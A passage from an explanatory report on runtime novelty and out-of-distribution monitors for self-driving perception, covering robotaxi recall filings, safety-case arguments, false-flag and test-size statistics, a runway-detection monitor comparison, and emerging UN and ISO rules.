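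A restriction is the fastest remedy because it needs only a rule about where or when to drive. It works when someone can predict where the hazard will be, as when weather services forecast floods or road authorities announce planned closures. For unpredictable hazards, such as a mattress in the road or a sudden police roadblock, the fleet depends on what each car detects by itself.

Pooled drift detection looks more useful at this scale than it did for the first deer. CUSUM needed about 590 objects in the earlier example, which is half a minute of data at 20 objects per second. Even a class a hundred times rarer might show up in a large fleet's data within days. But the monitor would need scores that rise for the hazard, and cones, police cars and school buses look ordinary. The filings describe people reviewing incidents after a car had done something wrong, and none reports that a statistical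 alarm found the problem.

### Missing information in the filings

Recall filings describe only failures. If Waymo's cars had detected 1,000 strange objects and stopped safely for 990 of them, the filings would describe at most the other ten. Filings can prove that a kind of failure occurs, but they can't be used to calculate the share of novel objects a monitor detects or its false alarm rate.

The recall filings also rely on the companies' own brief descriptions of their software. Waymo and Zoox left the field for the cause of the defect blank in the filings on floods, construction zones and smoke, and in the filing on chains and gates the field reads "not reported". The only information about the causes is a sentence or two elsewhere in each filing, which outsiders cannot check against the vehicle's data.

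The figure of 3,871 vehicles is a poor measure of risk because it counts every car with the affected software, and only 13 of the listed cases involved a car in a closed zone. Calculating a rate would require the number of closed zones the cars approached, or at least the miles they drove on freeways. Waymo lists 13 cases in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts don't show whether the June update lowered the rate per mile, or by how much, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had expanded its service in August, and restrictions applied during part of both periods.

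Zoox's statement that the smoke incident is the only one of its kind has the same weakness. At 95% confidence, one observed event is compatible with an expected number of such events between 0.03 and 5.6 for the same amount of driving.

No filing found so far reports a novelty score, the threshold in use or whether a novelty monitor was running. The filings also give only dates, but analyzing detection delay requires times to a tenth of a second. Only the Tempe investigation provides those, because the NTSB had access to the vehicle's records. The NTSB is now investigating two Waymo incidents from January 2026. In one, a car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and in the other, cars passed a stopped school bus. The NTSB's reports may contain similar timelines, though neither children nor school buses should be novel classes for a robotaxi.

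## From benchmark scores to a safety case

Before a company deploys a vehicle, it has to argue that the vehicle is safe enough to drive. It usually does so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A novelty monitor's benchmark score can be part of that evidence, but the developer must first work out what the score implies about the monitor's performance on the road.

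### Where a novelty monitor enters the argument

Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build a safety case. The engineers first identify what the whole vehicle must avoid, such as hitting a pedestrian, and use this to derive requirements for each learned component. They then collect evidence that each component meets its requirements under stated assumptions about the vehicle's surroundings. The operator has to keep the safety case up to date while the vehicle is in service.

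A much simplified argument about a mattress in the lane might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The sensors register the object in time | Track tests with objects of many sizes and materials |
| The monitor flags it in time | Detection delay on video, at the threshold used in the vehicle |
| The planner stops the vehicle for a flagged object | Simulation and track tests that include braking |
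| False flags do not cause dangerous braking | Many hours of ordinary driving |

An AUROC supports only part of the second claim, because it measures neither the delay nor performance at a particular threshold. The steps in the first three claims must also succeed in sequence, so if each succeeds 99% of the time, given that the previous one did, the vehicle stops for 97% of such objects.

The monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the operational design domain, such as the Chinese sign in their traffic-sign example, from inputs inside it that the model never learned. The model may fail to learn a European sign because the sign is rare in the training set, or because the chosen training settings left a gap despite adequate data.

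These cases need different monitors. A vehicle often needs no novelty score to detect that it has left its domain, because it can check its position, its speed or the weather. A novelty score may flag a sign that was missing from the training data, but it probably won't flag a sign that the model saw often and failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training data.

The developer's responsibility also depends on whether the vehicle has left its domain. If it has, the safety case no longer covers normal driving, and the vehicle needs a safe way to stop or hand over control. A deer on a rural European road is within the domain of a vehicle approved for such roads, so the safety case has to cover it even though the detector has no deer class.

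Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a monitor's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. Their example of an unusual but harmless input is a black ceiling above a robot that learned to avoid collisions under white ceilings.

### From a false-flag rate to flags per hour

Several of the benchmark results for object detectors use a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects and wrongly flags the other 5%. With 10 known objects per frame and 10 frames per second, the monitor makes 360,000 decisions an hour. A 5% false-flag rate produces 18,000 false flags an hour, or five every second. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 360,000, or about 3 in a million.

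Tracking reduces the number of decisions by linking the boxes around one object across frames. If each object stays in view for five seconds, the 360,000 boxes belong to 7,200 objects. The number of objects wrongly flagged per hour then depends on the flagging rule and on how errors are correlated:

| Rule for flagging a tracked object | Errors independent between frames | Same error in every frame of an object |
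|---|---|---|
| At least one frame above the threshold | about 6,600 | 360 |
| Three consecutive frames above the threshold | about 40 | 360 |

Correlation improves the first rule and worsens the second, and results for real video fall between the two columns. Tracking also adds a failure mode, because a tracker that loses an object's history, as Uber's did in Tempe, may also lose the object's earlier flags.

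The planner can ignore most flags on objects far from the vehicle's path. If one object in 20 is close enough to matter, the three-frame rule leaves 2 to 18 false flags an hour, which is still too many for the vehicle to brake hard at each one.

An hourly average can also hide periods when one condition causes errors on several objects. A rate of 360 false flags an hour averages one every ten seconds. But if low sun causes nearly all of them within ten minutes, the vehicle is almost unusable for those ten minutes and drives normally for the other 50. A safety case should therefore report the false-flag rate separately for different streets, weather and times of day.

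### How many novel objects a test needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of novel objects. The probability that it misses none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the developer must therefore test the detector on about 3,000 novel objects without a miss. One miss raises the required number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

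Road datasets are far smaller. STU, the LiDAR dataset, has 70 sequences with unknown objects. If each contained one object and a monitor missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 4%. RoadObstacle21 has 327 test images but only 31 kinds of object. If detection depends mainly on the kind of object, the test is closer to 31 independent encounters, and the bound is about 9%. These datasets are still useful for comparing today's monitors, whose miss rates are far above these bounds, but they are too small to establish that a very good monitor meets the required standard.

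False flags are easier to test because ordinary driving is plentiful. By the same formula, 3,000 hours without a false emergency stop support a claim of less than one per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 300 cars can cover that in a day if each drives for ten hours.

A fleet could also collect novel objects, but much more slowly. If each car meets one in its lane every 1,000 hours, 3,000 encounters take three million hours. Waymo's 3,871 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about 11 weeks. The count would have to include the objects the monitor missed, and finding those requires human review or another sensor. Updating the detector during those weeks would weaken the evidence, because the result applies to the version tested.

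The larger difficulty is that the bound holds only if the test objects come from the same population as the objects the vehicle will meet later, and nobody can list that population. A test with 3,000 staged objects measures the monitor's performance only on objects the organisers thought to include. Objects encountered on the road avoid this bias, but they represent only the roads and seasons in which the fleet drove.

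Training the detector on the novel objects developers find also changes which objects count as novel. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next novel object belongs to an unseen kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of objects. If 300 of the 3,000 objects were the only one of their kind, that chance is about 10%. Once developers have trained the detector on everything they found, only those unseen kinds remain novel. The 300 one-off objects are the best evidence of how well the detector will handle them. With no misses among those 300, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1%, not the 0.1% calculated from all 3,000.

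### Unusual inputs or wrong outputs

These calculations assume that the monitor's job is to recognise unusual objects. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it should catch the model's errors instead. If f(x) is the model's output for an input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the ideal monitor is

m(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and 1 otherwise

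where 1 means "reject". They call this out-of-model-scope detection. The evaluation needs correct answers, but the monitor itself runs without them, unlike error-based drift detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors, uses the same definition.

One of their reasons is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary when conditions change gradually. In their example, brightening test images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80% at one brightness level and to 38% at a much higher one. Anyone with the labels can check whether each output is correct, but nothing in the images determines the level at which they become out-of-distribution.

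A second reason is that models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every unusual image and no others. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unusual images, nine of which contained novel classes. In the novel-class tests, the classifier was wrong on every flagged image, because it had no label for the correct class. But in most of these tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all on images of known classes.

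That share would be much larger on a road, where novel objects are rarer than in these tests. If one object in 1,000 is novel and the classifier mislabels 5% of the others, it makes about 50 errors on known objects for each novel object. A perfect novelty detector would catch only 2% of all errors. However, most of the other errors may be harmless, such as calling a van a lorry, so counting all errors equally can also mislead.

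The choice of evaluation also changed which of six real monitors looked best. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of internal values seen in training and rejects inputs that fall outside it, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the OOD evaluation. Guérin and colleagues then improved a simple version of it by leaving out misclassified training images. Its average recall for errors rose from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%.

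If the test labels cover only known classes, as they do for the monitor that predicts missed people, error-based evaluation still does not count a deer that the detector fails to box.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The team, which included Guérin and two other researchers from the earlier paper, trained a small YOLO detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others.

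- The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within a defined approach path.
- The OOD monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the image, and rejects values that were extreme in training.
- The error monitor compares values inside the detector with those recorded during correct detections.

Many researchers would call the third an OOD monitor too, because it checks for unusual values, but Dario and colleagues reserve that name for monitors that examine only the input.

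They count an image as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws a wrong box, and they report three shares of all images. The safety gain is the share that are errors and that the monitor rejects, the residual hazard is the share that are errors but that the monitor accepts, and the availability cost is the share that the detector processes correctly but the monitor rejects.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
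|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But rejecting images at random would also produce a safety gain, so the useful comparison is the share of rejected images that contain errors. This share is 38% for the error monitor, but only 22% for the domain monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor, barely above the 20% among all images. Together, the three monitors reject 41% of all images and catch 48% of the errors. The experiment therefore supports Guérin and colleagues' argument on ordinary images.

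The results change when the images are corrupted. The table gives the share of images that each monitor rejects and, in brackets, the share of rejected images that contain errors. A monitor is better than chance only if the figure in brackets exceeds the error rate in the second column.

| Images | Detector's error rate | OOD monitor | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 19% (21%) | 11% (38%) |
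| Light fog | 24% | 40% (22%) | 13% (40%) |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% (31%) | 17% (36%) |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% (32%) | 15% (25%) |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% (82%) | 13% (36%) |

Under heavy noise, the detector fails on 82% of the images, and the error monitor accepts nearly all of these failures, probably because the noise distorts the internal values it relies on. The OOD monitor catches every failure because it rejects almost every image. It detects that conditions have changed but doesn't distinguish good outputs from bad ones. That is still useful when the failure rate is this high, since a pilot or another landing system can take over.

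The experiment does not test any novel class. A lorry on the runway might leave brightness, saturation and the other image properties almost unchanged. Dario and colleagues also score each image separately, although a landing approach produces a long series of similar images. They call the current availability levels insufficient for safety-critical use.

### The case for keeping OOD detection

The noise results illustrate why an OOD monitor should remain in the system even if error-based evaluation is the better test. A second safeguard helps most when it fails at different times from the first. If a detector misses 5% of objects and a monitor misses 10%, both miss 0.5% of objects if their failures are independent. If the monitor fails whenever the detector does, both miss 5%. Hodge and colleagues note that a monitor built into the model is efficient, but its performance depends closely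 on the model's. A separate monitor can be more independent, though it may still share the same camera and training data.

OOD detection is also particularly suited to novel classes because, unlike the monitor that predicts missed people, it needs no examples of failure. However, it is still unreliable for classes that resemble known ones.

A correct output on an unfamiliar input may be worth rejecting too, because the safety case contains evidence only for conditions inside the defined domain. A few correct outputs elsewhere do not show that the next one will be correct. The error count may therefore understate the value of Dario and colleagues' domain monitor. By that measure the monitor looks almost useless, because the detector works nearly as well outside the approach path as inside it.

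A developer can keep an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor and evaluate it by the errors it catches, weighted by the harm each could cause. The OOD result can still help diagnose those errors by distinguishing gaps in the training data from mistakes on familiar inputs.

### What standards and regulations require

Three voluntary standards give developers a framework for this argument:

| Standard | Publication | Unknown scenarios | After release |
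|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality | 2022 | Reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level | Monitor vehicles in the field and respond to new hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | December 2024 | Address the limits of the training data and model in a safety argument | Plan measures for operation, including data collection and updates |
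| UL 4600, on autonomous products | 2020, third edition 2023 | Identify unknowns and gaps in the safety case | Track indicators that could show a claim to be false |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a working detector misses a mattress. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Testing should uncover unknown hazardous scenarios so that developers can deal with them. ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar ideas to machine learning, and UL 4600 is built around the safety case. None of the three sets a miss rate that every novelty monitor must meet.

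The UN has now made the safety case part of its vehicle rules. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first text, listed as UN Regulation No. 185 on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including EU members and Japan. The second, identified as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 in Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also reaches countries outside that system, such as the United States and China.

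Neither text becomes binding everywhere as soon as it is adopted. Gardner wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* (July 2026) that the date of entry into force was still unconfirmed. The treaty behind Regulation No. 185 gives countries six months to object, which suggests it will enter into force in early 2027. The global regulation becomes binding in a country only after a further step in that country's own law.

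According to Gardner, the new rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to create no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to support this with a safety case, an audited safety management system and a mixture of simulation, track tests and real driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft rules set no single performance metric. A manufacturer's AUROC, good or poor, does not by itself decide approval.

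A UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, defines automated driving systems as able to manage all situations "reasonably expected" in their operational design domain. The treatment of unknown objects depends partly on the word "reasonably". It is reasonable to expect that something will fall off a lorry, even if nobody could list every kind of object that might, so a safety case should cover unlisted solid objects as a group. Gardner's summary mentions no requirement for a novelty monitor, which leaves manufacturers free to rely on an obstacle detector that does not need class names.

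The EU has had a type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the text on EUR-Lex, it covers the traffic scenarios relevant to the system, the manufacturer's safety management and the criteria for judging test results. It also specifies what data manufacturers must report to the authorities from vehicles in use.

Reporting after approval could supply some of the novel objects that tests lack. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the UN draft required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences" and to equip vehicles with a recorder for safety-relevant data. A crash caused by a missed mattress would presumably qualify. If the vehicle passes beside the mattress without detecting it, the miss may not trigger a report, so the reports would undercount misses much as recall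 filings do. Storing the novelty score and its threshold with each recorded event would at least let investigators calculate the detection delay.

Officials are still deciding what counts as reportable. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would count performance limitations within the operational design domain if they present an unreasonable risk or exceed expected variability. That could cover a class of objects that the detector repeatedly ignores. The guidance was due for further work at a UN session in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

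GlobalAutoRegs lists candidate amendments that the European Commission put forward on 2 October 2026 for the next phase of the UN rules. They would define the types of reportable occurrence more objectively and require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan could specify how quickly an operator must restrict the rest of its fleet after one vehicle fails to recognise a hazard.
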